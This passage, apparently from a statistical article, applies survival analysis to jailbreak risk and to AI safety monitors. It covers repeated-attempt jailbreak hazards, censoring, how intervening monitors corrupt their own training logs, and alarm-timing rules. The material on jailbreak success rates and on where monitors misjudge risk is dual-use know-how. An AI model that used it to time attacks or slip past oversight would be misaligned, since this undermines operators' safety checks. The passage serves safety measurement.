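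Language made little consistent difference to the risk. Of the 18 confidence intervals for the hazard ratio against English, 13 included 1. For Gemini 3 Flash, the risk was higher in French, Ukrainian and Urdu (the interval for Urdu was 1.18 to 2.08). For Qwen3-Next, it was lower in Hindi and Telugu. Talokar and colleagues traced the lower figures mainly to clumsy use of tools in those languages, so the agent often failed at the harmful task instead of refusing it. An adversary who could use any of the seven languages succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 77% of cases, up from 44% in English alone. The increase is partly due to having up to 70 attempts instead of ten.

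Instructions to the agent mattered more than language. Talokar and colleagues told Qwen3-Next to refuse if the request or the conversation so far clearly revealed a harmful plan. Its score for completing harmful tasks fell by 37% on average, while its score on harmless tasks fell by about 6%. A filter that checked the user's messages for attacks lowered the harmful score by less than 4% in every language.

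The study doesn't report whether the hazard rises or falls from one attempt to the next, and hazard ratios don't reveal its shape.

In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, which Topol (2026) calls preliminary, he examined how the risk of failure changes over repeated attempts. He sent 60 harmful requests to each of three small language models, repeating each request word for word until the model complied or had resisted ten times. Phi-3 Mini eventually complied with 52% of the requests, Llama 3.2 with 10% and Qwen3 4B with 7%.

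The published survival figures imply that Phi-3 Mini's hazard fell from an average of about 11% per try over the first five tries to 3% over the last five. Topol describes the other two hazards as largely constant, but they are based on six events for Llama and four for Qwen, which is few enough to fit almost any trend. Five of Llama's six events came in the first five tries, while Qwen's were split evenly between the first five and the last five. Some of the events may not be real, because the judge model disagreed with human labels in 17% of cases in a separate check.

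*Kaplan–Meier curves*, which estimate survival from the share of remaining cases that fail at each turn, can also follow a single conversation. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) plots them for ten-turn conversations with models that handle images as well as text. A conversation fails at the first turn with a safety score below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. The original models' survival often dropped below one half, and extra safety training moved failures to later turns or beyond the tenth.

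### When the weakest cases fail first

The average hazard can fall from turn to turn even if no conversation becomes safer, so a falling hazard doesn't necessarily mean that a model becomes safer the longer it resists. Suppose that the hazard at every turn is 50% in 200 fragile conversations and 5% in 800 sturdy ones.

| Turn | Fragile conversations left | Sturdy conversations left | Events at this turn | Average hazard |
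|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 140 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 100 | 760 | 88 | 10.2% |
| 3 | 50 | 722 | 61 | 7.9% |
| 4 | 25 | 686 | 47 | 6.6% |

Most of the fragile conversations fail within a few turns, so the sturdy ones make up a growing share of the rest, and the average hazard falls toward 5%. Statisticians call such hidden differences *frailty*.

Frailty probably explains much of Topol's result for Phi-3 Mini. The model complied with 80% of the requests for misinformation but only 25% of those about illegal activities, so some requests succeeded more easily than others. It is unclear from the paper whether every repeat started in a fresh conversation. If it did, the model had no record of earlier tries, and its probability of complying with a given request was the same each time. Any decline beyond chance would then have to come from the mix of requests.

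Bogdanov and colleagues found a similar decline in the hazard and could remove one likely cause of it. Their agents could claim a small reward or wait for a larger one. The rules allowed them to claim the small reward, so doing so was a lapse of patience, not a harm. About one in six runs ended in such a claim. The hazard was 6.2% at the first of the 20 steps and averaged about 0.7% over the other 19.

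Many of the agents had personas, such as a child or someone who craves the reward. When the researchers removed the personas, the early spike shrank. Frailty would produce this result, because the personas made some runs much more fragile than others. But frailty may not be the whole explanation, since a persona could also have its strongest effect on an agent's first decision.

The average also hides differences between models. The hazard was low and nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early spike. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and a second rise from about step 14. These groups are tentative, because the paper puts Qwen3-235B with the flat models in one place and the early-spike models in another, and GPT-4o-mini's flat curve is based on very few claims.

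Fixed differences between runs can't explain the late rise. If each run had a constant hazard, the average hazard could only fall or stay level as fragile runs dropped out. Something must have changed during the runs, perhaps the length of the waiting record or the number of steps left. The agents' stated reasons also changed, with impulse accounting for 43% of early claims but 16% of late ones, while fatigue and weighing of drawbacks became more common. Bogdanov and colleagues caution that the agents may only be repeating the way people talk about waiting.

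A monitor that uses only the turn number should forecast the falling average, since a conversation in the table that has lasted four turns is very likely a sturdy one. But continuing a fragile conversation does not make it safer, so a monitor that already identifies fragile conversations by their features should not lower its estimate just because more turns have passed. The average also depends on the share of conversations that are fragile. If 600 of the 1,000 were fragile, the hazard at turn 1 would be 32% instead of 14%. A monitor fitted to test conversations full of determined adversaries could therefore be badly wrong about ordinary customers.

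### Agents on long tasks

The same problem has complicated a debate about agents. METR, which evaluates AI models, tests agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a person needs to complete them. Toby Ord observed in 2025 that a constant hazard per minute explained the results well, but in 2026 he concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a plot of success against task length can't support Ord's later conclusion.

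Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the plot mixes tasks where failure is more likely with tasks where it is less likely. Zhao proves that METR's type of curve can often come from tasks whose hazard falls, stays level or rises. All three are possible whenever the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is less than a quarter of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

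Repeated runs of the same task supply some of the missing information, because how often they agree shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs on 30-minute tasks. If the tasks are equally hard, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If half of the tasks are trivial and the rest impossible, both runs will succeed half of the time.

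Zhao uses this to test whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant during a run. If it is constant, two successful 30-minute runs are as likely as one successful 60-minute run, because either way the agent has to get through 60 minutes. If it rises, an agent that reaches the second half of a 60-minute run is more likely to fail there than in a new 30-minute run. The agent is then more likely to complete two 30-minute runs than one 60-minute run, and its chance of completing both equals its chance of completing a single run shorter than 60 minutes. For the strongest models, Zhao's median estimates of this shorter length are about 39 minutes in METR's older data and 43 minutes in the newer data.

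No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older data, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models, even when Zhao compared only runs from separate batches. In the newer data, that comparison was possible for five models, and the evidence pointed to a rising hazard for three of them. But when he used only tasks that people had been timed on, the evidence did not point to a rising hazard for any of the ten strongest models. The test also assumes that easy and hard tasks come in the same proportions at every length, and that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. If long tasks are harder for agents than their length alone would make them, the same pattern could appear even if risk does not rise during a task.

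Two other studies offer weaker evidence that the hazard rises. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This average appears to include steps after an agent's first error, and the study also finds that agents rarely recover from one. The decline could therefore come from runs that had already gone wrong, whereas a hazard is measured only on runs that are still free of errors.

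*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks grouped by length. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. If its hazard were constant, it would have solved 0.758⁴, or about 33%, of tasks four times as long, but it solved only 22.2%. The same calculation for the average of all ten models gives roughly 34%, but they solved 50.5%. Longer tasks also seem to have been harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first part in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones.

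*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites more direct evidence that one mistake makes another more likely. In repeated runs, a tool call that departed from the usual sequence raised the chance of another departure at the next call by 22.7 percentage points. That comparison controls for model and task, so a mix of easy and hard tasks is unlikely to explain the increase. The paper also cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Task difficulty may account for part of that gap, since a hard task makes both the first failure and the next one more likely.

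## What if the interaction ends before any harm is seen?

Many conversations stop before anyone can tell whether they would have led to harm, for example because a customer closes the chat or a test run reaches its limit of ten rounds. Statisticians call this *censoring*. Researchers know only that no harm had appeared by the last turn they saw. How they treat such conversations can greatly change the estimated risk.

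In an invented set of 100 conversations, 10 turn harmful at turn 1, and 20 of the others then stop. Of the remaining 70, 14 turn harmful at turn 2 and 16 stop. Of the remaining 40, 12 turn harmful at turn 3, and the other 28 are still harmless when observation ends. What is the risk of harm within three turns?

Counting the conversations that stopped early as safe gives a harm rate of (10 + 14 + 12)/100 = 36%. That is too low if any of them would have turned harmful later. Dropping those 36 conversations leaves 64, of which 36 turned harmful, or 56%. This rate tends to be too high because it includes every harmful conversation but leaves out many that were harmless for a turn or two before they stopped.

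The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each conversation for as long as it lasts.

| Turn | Still running and safe at the start | Turn harmful | Then stop | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 70 | 14 | 16 | 20% | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 |
| 3 | 40 | 12 | – | 30% | 0.72 × 0.70 = 0.504 |

The risk of harm by the end of turn 3 is 1 − 0.504 = 49.6%. This assumes that people who left would have faced the same risk as those who stayed. For those who stayed after turn 1, the risk over turns 2 and 3 was 1 − 0.80 × 0.70 = 44%. At that rate, about 8.8 of the 20 conversations that ended after turn 1 would have turned harmful. The risk at turn 3 was 30%, which adds 4.8 of the 16 conversations that ended after turn 2. Together with the 36 recorded harmful conversations, these give the same total of 49.6.

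Without any assumption about the people who left, the data can only place the share of conversations that would turn harmful between 36%, if none of theirs would have, and 72%, if all of theirs would have.

### Limits and medians

Censoring is easy to handle when every case runs until it fails or reaches the same limit. The Kaplan–Meier estimate at that limit is the share of cases that reached it without failing. Talokar and colleagues use the estimator this way, with a limit of ten attempts per task. They allow the time to the first jailbreak to be infinite because some tasks might never produce one.

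A median time to failure can be misleading if it leaves out censored cases, such as requests that had not succeeded when testing stopped. Topol reports a median time to jailbreak of 2 tries for both Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2, although Llama resisted all ten tries on 90% of the requests. A median over all requests is the try by which half have succeeded, and Llama did not reach that point within ten tries. For Phi-3 Mini, 57% of requests had still failed after five tries and 48% after ten, so the median must be from 6 to 10. The reported figures look like medians of the successful requests only. Topol also contrasts Phi-3 Mini's median of 1 try on misinformation with 7 for Llama, but Llama's 7 seems to be based on a single success in 20 requests.

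Bogdanov and colleagues report a median of 17 steps before an agent claims the small reward. This can't be the median for all their runs, because most ended without a claim.

### When leaving is related to risk

The standard estimate is right only if the people who leave at a given turn would have met harm as often afterward as the people who stay. When this fails, statisticians speak of *informative censoring*. (Topol uses the phrase differently, to say that resisting ten tries is evidence of robustness. A limit of ten tries for every request is not informative in the statistical sense.)

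In real conversations, the assumption is likely to fail. If a filter ends sessions when the latest message looks dangerous, the riskiest conversations disappear and the estimate is too low. If curious users give up after the chatbot refuses while determined ones rephrase the request, the users who leave are less risky than those who stay, and the estimate is too high. An attacker may also abandon a conversation and open a new one, so the harm occurs under a different conversation number. When a distressed user closes the window, the harm may follow offline, where even a complete transcript would not show it.

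Automated tests have the same problem in a milder form. In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), one language model attacks another, and a run ends at a jailbreak, at round ten, or when the attacker refuses twice in a row to continue. The attacker probably refuses most often when the request is extreme, and the target may also be more likely to refuse such requests. If so, treating the abandoned runs as ordinary censored runs would overstate the risk.

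The table of 100 conversations would look the same whether the people who left were harmless or attackers, so no test on those numbers can show which they were. Knowing why each conversation ended helps. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) advises researchers to report their stopping rules and to save the scores and decisions that ended each search, including failed calls and retries. Chat logs would similarly need to record whether the user left, the filter stopped the conversation or the connection dropped.

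### What the remedies assume

Sometimes leaving ends the risk. If a customer closes the chat because her blender now works, there is no later turn at which the chatbot could grant her a forbidden refund. Leaving is then a *competing event*, and the right measure is the cumulative incidence introduced earlier, here 1 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 36%. This is the share of conversations that turn harmful when people leave as they do now, while the 49.6% estimates the share that would turn harmful if everyone stayed for three turns. A shop deciding how many staff it needs to handle bad refunds needs the 36%. That figure can mislead when comparing two chatbots, because a chatbot that annoyed every user into leaving after one turn would score 10%.

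Weighting also estimates the risk if every conversation had continued, but it allows the chance of stopping to depend on things the researcher has recorded. Each conversation that continued counts for itself and for similar ones that stopped. Suppose 30 of the 90 conversations that were safe after turn 1 included a refusal, and 15 of those 30 stopped, compared with 5 of the other 60. Each conversation that continued after a refusal gets a weight of 30/15 = 2, and each that continued without one gets 60/55, or about 1.09. If 6 of the 14 harmful conversations at turn 2 had included a refusal at turn 1, the weighted count is 6 × 2 + 8 × 1.09 = 20.7. Adding the 10 harmful conversations from turn 1 gives a risk of 30.7% by turn 2, compared with 28% in the unweighted table.

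This weighting works if, among conversations with a refusal, the users who left resemble those who stayed. It can't correct for unrecorded reasons for leaving, such as the user's intentions. Every type of conversation also needs a reasonable chance of continuing. If only 1 in 50 continues after a refusal, each of those gets a weight of 50, and the estimate changes sharply with every new case.

Other models assume that some conversations would never turn harmful, however long they lasted. If p is the share of such conversations, the survival curve levels off at p instead of falling toward zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) needed such a group because many of its harmful requests never succeeded in 100 tries. But a request with a 0.1% chance of success per try has about a 90% chance of failing all 100 tries, and it will probably succeed at least once in 1,000. Data that stop at 100 tries can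 hardly distinguish such a request from one that would never succeed, so the estimate of p depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

Methods that rely on such assumptions can still predict well. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* assumes that the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The method used 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. However, those attempts were repeated samples under test conditions, so the method may not be as accurate for chats that people choose to leave.

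A sensitivity analysis varies the assumption about what would have happened in the missing conversations. If those who left had half the hazard of those who stayed at every later turn, the risk over three turns in the example would be 43.1%. If they had double the hazard, it would be 60.8%. The range from 36% to 72% is safe but too wide for most decisions. Someone with grounds to think that the hazard for those who left is between half and double that of those who stayed can narrow it to 43–61%.

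### Spending a limited number of test turns

In a test, researchers choose how long each conversation runs, so they know the probability of continuing without having to estimate it, and they can use this to save money. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) count how many responses to a prompt a model generates until one is unsafe. For each new prompt, they want a lower bound on this number that holds 90% of the time. A bound of 40 means that the first unsafe response should come no earlier than the 40th.

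The researchers first train a program to predict, for any prompt, the number of responses before which a given share of failures would occur. Because these predictions may be off, the researchers correct them using a separate set of calibration prompts. They randomly choose whether to run each of these prompts up to a provisional bound or not at all. Stopping halfway would use up responses, usually without showing whether the bound holds. If a prompt had a one-in-four chance of running and produced an unsafe response before its bound, it counts as four failures. The researchers then choose the highest bounds that keep the weighted failure rate at or below 10%.

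Prompts with longer bounds use more of the testing budget, so they get a smaller chance of running. The average weight is lowest within that budget when each prompt's chance is inversely proportional to the square root of its bound, so a prompt with a bound four times as long gets half the chance, as long as neither chance reaches 100%.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the predictions being accurate, but it is weaker than the 90% target suggests. With confidence 1 − δ, the bound holds for a new prompt with a probability of at least

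0.90 − √((2γ² + 5)/n × ln(1/δ))

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ the largest possible weight. With 20,000 prompts, a largest weight of 10 and 95% confidence, the subtracted term is 0.175, so the guaranteed level is only 72.5%. With a largest weight of 2, it is 85.6%. Capping the weights therefore matters a good deal.

In practice the method came much closer to its target. Davidov and colleagues tested it on a small Llama model that completed sentences from a collection of 99,442, and an automatic classifier labeled the toxic completions. The bounds held close to 90% of the time at every budget tried, while a simpler way of allocating the budget produced bounds that failed too often when the budget was small. But the budget covers only calibration, and training used 500 responses for each of about 50,000 prompts, or roughly 25 million of the experiment's 30 million responses.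 The 90% is also an average over all prompts, so a developer who picks out the prompts with the highest bounds can't assume that 90% of those bounds hold.

Davidov and colleagues fix the length of each run before it starts. If they cut runs short because the responses looked safe, the stopping time would depend on the risk, and the guarantee would no longer apply. This is a serious restriction for conversations, because the first five turns often show whether a sixth is worth running. Feldman and Romano address this problem in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026) with DAPRO, a method that allocates the budget dynamically in multi-turn tests. In principle, testers can base the probability of continuing on the transcript so far, as long as they record that probability and let a random draw decide. A conversation that passes two draws with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 had a 20% chance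 of getting that far, so it counts as five conversations.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) later extended the idea to tasks that arrive one after another. Its method sets an upper bound on the number of steps an agent needs to succeed and adjusts the bounds after every task. On 1,000 software tasks, the method could run an average of only 15 steps per task. The average bound was 113 steps, so it could check only about one bound in eight. The bounds still held 89.5% of the time against a target of 90%, compared with 81.7% for uncorrected predictions. Ordinary weighting, with an added penalty for tasks that were not run, reached 97.4%, but only by raising the average bound to 258 steps.

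In the software test, Lotan and colleagues used the number of entries in each agent's log as its time to success, even if the agent hadn't solved the problem. An agent that gave up after 60 entries therefore counts as having succeeded at entry 60, although giving up is a competing event. The test shows that the method can bound the length of a run on a small budget. The researchers also suggest using it for unsafe behavior, which would require logs that mark when that behavior first occurs.

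### When the monitor itself ends the conversation

In the earlier example, the online shop's monitor flagged 30 of the month's 40 forbidden refunds and 100 of the 2,000 harmless conversations, but nobody acted on the alarms. The shop now hands every flagged customer to a staff member, who prevents all 30 refunds.

The next month brings the same mix of customers, and the monitor is as good as before. It prevents 30 forbidden refunds, but each of those conversations looks like a false alarm in the log. The log now contains 10 forbidden refunds, none with an alarm, so recall appears to have dropped from 75% to 0%. It also contains 2,030 conversations without a forbidden refund, 130 of them with an alarm, so the false-alarm rate appears to have risen from 5% to 6.4%.

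Retraining on this log makes the monitor worse. Thirty conversations in which the chatbot made repeated concessions are now labeled "harmless", so the new monitor learns to give that pattern a low score. The refunds then resume and appear in the log as harmful, and the next round of retraining restores the old warning. The shop could repeat this cycle for months, while each new monitor looks better than the last on the data used to train it.

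A simple improvement is to record flagged conversations as censored at the alarm instead of harmless. This avoids the false labels, but the censoring is highly informative because the monitor ends conversations that look risky. Weighting can't correct for this if staff take over every conversation above the threshold, because no similarly risky conversations continue and can represent the ones that were stopped. For the same reason, Lotan and colleagues' method requires every task to have at least a small fixed chance of running up to its bound.

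The shop could create that chance by withholding a random tenth of its alarms. Of 130 alarms, it would withhold 13, and about 3 of those conversations would end in a forbidden refund. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 30 refunds among the 130 flagged conversations, which is the number that disappeared from the log. But with only 13 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the refund rate runs from about 5% to 54%, so the shop would need many months of withheld alarms to learn much. It would also find out whether handing customers over makes any difference.

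Silent alarms give more data. The monitor scores every conversation, but nobody sees the alarms, so nobody intervenes and all outcomes remain visible. This suits a trial period before the monitor goes live. But the results become outdated as users and chatbots change, and an operator that silences the alarms again to collect new data loses all the monitor's protection in the meantime.

Either way, the operator chooses to let some of the predicted harm happen. In the case of the three blenders, that is an ordinary business expense. But ignoring an alarm about a suicidal user or a weapon recipe to get a better estimate would be indefensible, and users who never agreed to the experiment would have good reason to object. Operators in such settings can instead randomize between two forms of help, such as a gentle message and an immediate handover to a person, so that every user gets help. They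 can also withhold alarms only for scores just above the threshold, where the case for stepping in is weakest, but then they learn little about interactions with high scores.

Lotan and colleagues suggest continuing an agent's stopped run in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the environment where the agent can do no damage. A coding agent can carry on in a copy of its files, so the operator can see whether it would have failed. For a chat, another model would have to play the user, and nobody knows whether the real user would have written the same messages.

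## When should a monitor warn and when should it wait?

If a monitor estimates a 30% risk of a forbidden refund after turn 4, it can alert a staff member immediately or read another turn first. Another turn usually makes the prediction more accurate, but the refund may go through in the meantime. Researchers study this choice as *early classification of time series*. A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a patient's blood pressure over a day, and the aim is to classify the sequence before all the measurements are in.

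Most methods divide the work. A classifier scores each prefix, and a separate stopping rule determines whether to act on the score or wait. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, a survey and benchmark, judge the combination by its average cost. The cost of a single decision is

C_m(ŷ | y) + C_d(t)

where y is the true outcome, ŷ the predicted one and t the turn of the decision. C_m is the cost of a wrong decision, and C_d is the cost of delay, which normally grows with t. For a monitor, predicting harm means raising an alarm. Reaching the end of a conversation without an alarm amounts to predicting that it is harmless.

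This formula applies the same penalty for delay in every conversation, which doesn't suit a monitor very well. Reading one more turn of a harmless chat has almost no downside, and delay is a serious problem only if harm occurs before the alarm. Renault and colleagues point out that the penalty for delay can depend on the true outcome, but they leave that case to future work.

### The price of one more turn

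Suppose a false alarm has a penalty of 1, a missed harm has a penalty of 10, and a correct alarm prevents the harm and has no penalty. If the chance of eventual harm is 30%, an alarm now has a 70% chance of being false, so its average penalty is 0.70.

Suppose also that the next turn will reveal for certain whether the conversation is harmful. A monitor that waits can then raise an alarm only where one is needed, so its only risk is that the harm arrives during that turn. If the chance of this, the hazard, is 2%, the expected loss from waiting is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20, and the monitor should wait. If the hazard is 10%, the expected loss is 1.00, and the monitor should raise the alarm now. The break-even point is 7%. The right action at a score of 30% therefore depends on the hazard, which a monitor that estimates only the eventual risk can't take into account.

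In practice, the next turn rarely reveals everything. If it reveals the truth only half the time, and the monitor otherwise raises the alarm one turn later, waiting still leads to a false alarm in 35% of cases. With a hazard of 2%, the total is 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55, so waiting is still better than 0.70, but the break-even hazard has dropped to 3.5%. In general, waiting is worthwhile if

hazard × cost of a missed harm < chance of learning the truth × chance that the conversation is harmless × cost of a false alarm

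If the next turn reveals nothing, the right-hand side is zero and waiting has no benefit. (The example ignores the possibility that the conversation recovers by itself.)

Few operators can quantify the damage a missed harm would do. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which concerns monitors for agents, describes a method that doesn't require this estimate. The operator sets a limit on the false-alarm rate and chooses the threshold with the highest recall within that limit. Guaranteeing that a monitor stays within the limit is a separate statistical problem. A limit chosen without weighing the benefits and drawbacks of intervening can also be far too high. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated when acting on alarms would be worthwhile in robots controlled by AI models. For one robot model, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but its false-alarm rate had to be below 1.01% for the interventions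 to be worthwhile. The researchers had aimed for 5%, and the actual rate was 7.25%. For another model, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

### Thresholds, forecasts and learned rules

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed threshold on the score. If a missed harm counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm, as above, a monitor that had to make a single, final decision should warn whenever the chance of harm, p, exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, because 10p is then greater than 1 − p. At a 30% chance of harm, it would warn whether the hazard was 2% or 10%. A slightly more complex method, called Stopping Rule, takes a weighted sum of the classifier's highest class probability, its lead over the second-highest and the share of the series that has passed, with weights tuned on past data. It acts when the sum is above zero, so the confidence it requires can change over time.

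Neither method estimates what waiting would bring. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2020), in *Early Classification of Time Series Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms*, call such rules myopic. Their own family of methods, Economy, forecasts the cost of deciding at each later turn and acts now only if no later turn looks cheaper. With two outcomes, the expected cost of deciding k turns from now is

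P(harm) × P(miss at t + k) × cost of a miss + P(no harm) × P(false alarm at t + k) × cost of a false alarm + C_d(t + k)

The error rates come from past trajectories that resembled the current one at turn t. Their outcomes are known, so the researchers can check how often the classifier was wrong about them at each later turn. One version, Economy-γ, treats trajectories as similar if the classifier was about equally confident about them, and uses a Markov chain to estimate how that confidence is likely to change.

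In the following invented case, 30% of similar past conversations ended in harm, the penalties are again 1 and 10, and each turn of delay adds 0.20.

| Decide | Misses among harmful | False alarms among harmless | Cost of errors | Cost of further delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 40% | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| In one turn | 10% | 20% | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| In two turns | 8% | 16% | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

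Economy would wait one turn, then repeat the whole calculation with the new message included.

CALIMERA trains regression models without using the groups. The models predict the difference between the penalty for deciding now and the lowest penalty for deciding later. Training starts at the last turn, where there is nothing left to wait for, and works backward one turn at a time to the first. The method acts as soon as the models predict that waiting won't reduce the penalty.

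A third approach uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program replays past trajectories, chooses after each turn whether to stop or continue, and receives a penalty for errors and delay. It gradually learns which choice tends to bring the lower penalty in each situation. ALERT, one such method, learns only the stopping rule, without changing the classifier. Other systems learn both together. A learned rule can use more information than a score and the elapsed time, but it takes longer to train and its decisions are harder to explain.

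### How well simple thresholds do

Renault and colleagues gave the main published stopping rules the same classifier, so that only the timing of decisions differed. In the standard setting, every error carried a penalty of 1 and the penalty for delay rose linearly. Across 77 datasets, Economy, CALIMERA, Stopping Rule and a plain threshold on the classifier's confidence clearly beat the other rules. The threshold was so simple that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had published it as a separate method. Many published methods did poorly. Always acting at the first opportunity, or always waiting until the end, beat most of them at seven of the ten weightings of error against delay.

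A second test was closer to safety monitoring. The penalty for a miss was 100 times that for a false alarm, a fifth of the cases belonged to the class to be caught, and the penalty for delay grew exponentially. Economy did best overall, followed closely by Stopping Rule. The plain threshold dropped out of the top group but still did well, partly by luck, because the delay penalty rose steeply only after about 60% of the series, when the classifier was usually already confident enough to trigger the threshold. A monitor would not have that much time in a conversation where harm can occur early.

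Removing the step that calibrated the classifier's probabilities also made CALIMERA perform much worse, but the threshold only a little worse. This is probably because CALIMERA uses the probabilities to calculate costs, while a threshold tuned on past data mainly needs riskier cases to get higher scores.

These results come from heart recordings, sensor readings and similar data, not from conversations. Each series had a fixed length, so the rules could account for the time left. A chat can end at any moment, which makes forecasts of later penalties less reliable.

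### When the costs change

A tuned threshold can become outdated even if the classifier stays accurate, because the consequences of errors can change. For example, false alarms disrupt a shop more in December, when its staff are busy, than in February. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues, 2026) simulates such changes with 20,000 artificial series. In one test, the weight on accuracy dropped suddenly from 0.8 to 0.4. In another, it fell gradually from 1 to 0.1 and rose again.

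Thresholds updated using the average of all past losses adapted poorly when costs changed, because losses under the old costs kept their full weight. A version that gradually reduced the weight of old losses did much better. Economy, ALERT and a neural-network version of CALIMERA did best. Economy needs no retraining when costs change, but it must be given the new costs. When costs instead varied at random from case to case, Economy did no better than a threshold, while ALERT and the neural-network version of CALIMERA still did better.

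A monitor is harder to train during deployment when its alarms lead to action. The new CALIMERA needs data on how each series would have continued after the decision, which an intervention makes impossible to observe. ALERT learns from the part of the series before its decision, but it still needs feedback on whether the decision was right, and an intervention hides that too. Economy avoids this problem as long as the shop can state its costs.

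### Evidence that comes late

All these rules depend on when the classifier receives useful evidence. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined this in three collections of dialogues and two of agent runs. Three language models read 100 complete failed trajectories from each collection and rated each turn's relevance to the failure from 1 to 5. The table counts turns with an average rating of at least 4.

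| Dataset | What counts as failure | Trajectories | Median length in turns | Highly relevant turns | Average position of the first one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Customer's problem stays unsolved | 24,128 | 53 | 4.7% | 73% of the way through |
| BETOLD | Appointment booking breaks down | 13,524 | 23 | 5.4% | 84% |
| Persuasion for Good | Person declines to donate to charity | 1,017 | 21 | 9.0% | 59% |
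| AppWorld | Agent fails a task using phone apps | 4,725 | 26 | 11.3% | 63% |
| ALFWorld | Agent fails a household task in a text world | 11,481 | 44 | 9.5% | 69% |

The first highly relevant turn would leave about 14 turns to act in a PCS chat of median length and about four in a BETOLD dialogue. One of the researchers rated 50 of the trajectories without seeing the models' ratings and found a similar pattern, although the correlation between individual ratings was only 0.49 to 0.74. The figures also depend on the counting rule. If a turn counts as relevant when two of the three models rate it 4 or higher, the share of relevant turns rises to between 7.5% and 15.7%.

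The raters knew how each trajectory ended, which makes some turns look more telling than they would have at the time. Other turns may contain faint clues that a rater would ignore but a classifier could use. The ratings therefore show where failures became obvious, not the earliest point at which anyone could have predicted them.

### Finding the telling turns without labels

The usual way to train an early classifier is to label every prefix of a conversation with the final outcome. A greeting at the start of a failed chat is then labeled a failure, even though the same greeting opens many successful ones. A score trained this way, which Baidya and colleagues call naive, rises early but is often wrong.

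They combined it with a second signal that also requires only the final outcome. One small network gives each turn a risk score between 0 and 1, and another gives it an attention weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The prediction for the whole trajectory is the weighted sum of the risk scores. Suppose four turns have risk scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. With equal weights, the prediction is 0.375. With weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.80 and 0.10, it is 0.765. If the trajectory failed, the second prediction is more accurate, so training shifts weight toward the third turn. Over thousands of trajectories, the networks learn which kinds of turn distinguish failures from successes without any labels for individual turns.

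The attention weights depend on the whole trajectory, which a live monitor doesn't have. Another network therefore learns to estimate each turn's final weight from the turns so far. The monitor multiplies this estimate by the turn's risk score and keeps the ten largest results so far. A final network combines these ten numbers, the naive score and the elapsed time into a probability of failure.

Both signals are necessary because the evidence from attention, used alone with a threshold, rose too late to be a good basis for early alarms. Its maximum accuracy was still higher than the combined score's on all five datasets, for example 89% against 81% on PCS.

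### One rule for several preferences

The stopping rule in the same study, α-STOP, lets an operator choose how to balance accuracy against speed. Its penalty for a trajectory is

α × (1 if the decision is wrong, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × share of the time used

With α = 0.8, waiting through half of the available time adds a penalty of 0.1. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an error by more than 12.5 percentage points, since 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1. With α = 0.5, the same wait would have to lower that chance by more than 50 points.

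Earlier learned rules needed separate training for each value of α. α-STOP takes α as an input, so the operator can change it at any time without retraining. Its other inputs are the failure probability, the signals behind it, the elapsed time and a numerical summary of the text. It first learns to imitate the best fixed threshold for each of eleven values of α, then improves by reinforcement learning on replays with randomly chosen values. Higher values of α generally led to later alarms, as intended.

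Baidya and colleagues compared methods by *hypervolume*. Each setting of a method gives an accuracy and an average alarm time, and the hypervolume is the area of all combinations that at least one setting matches or beats. A method that always predicted correctly at the start would score 1.

| Dataset | Naive score with threshold | Combined score with threshold | Combined score with the better of two earlier learned rules | Combined score with α-STOP | Large language model with threshold |
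|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.644 | 0.694 | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.710 |
| BETOLD | 0.464 | 0.511 | 0.410 | 0.584 | 0.505 |
| Persuasion for Good | 0.654 | 0.675 | 0.609 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
| AppWorld | 0.702 | 0.712 | 0.701 | 0.744 | 0.719 |
| ALFWorld | 0.879 | 0.887 | 0.869 | 0.896 | 0.846 |

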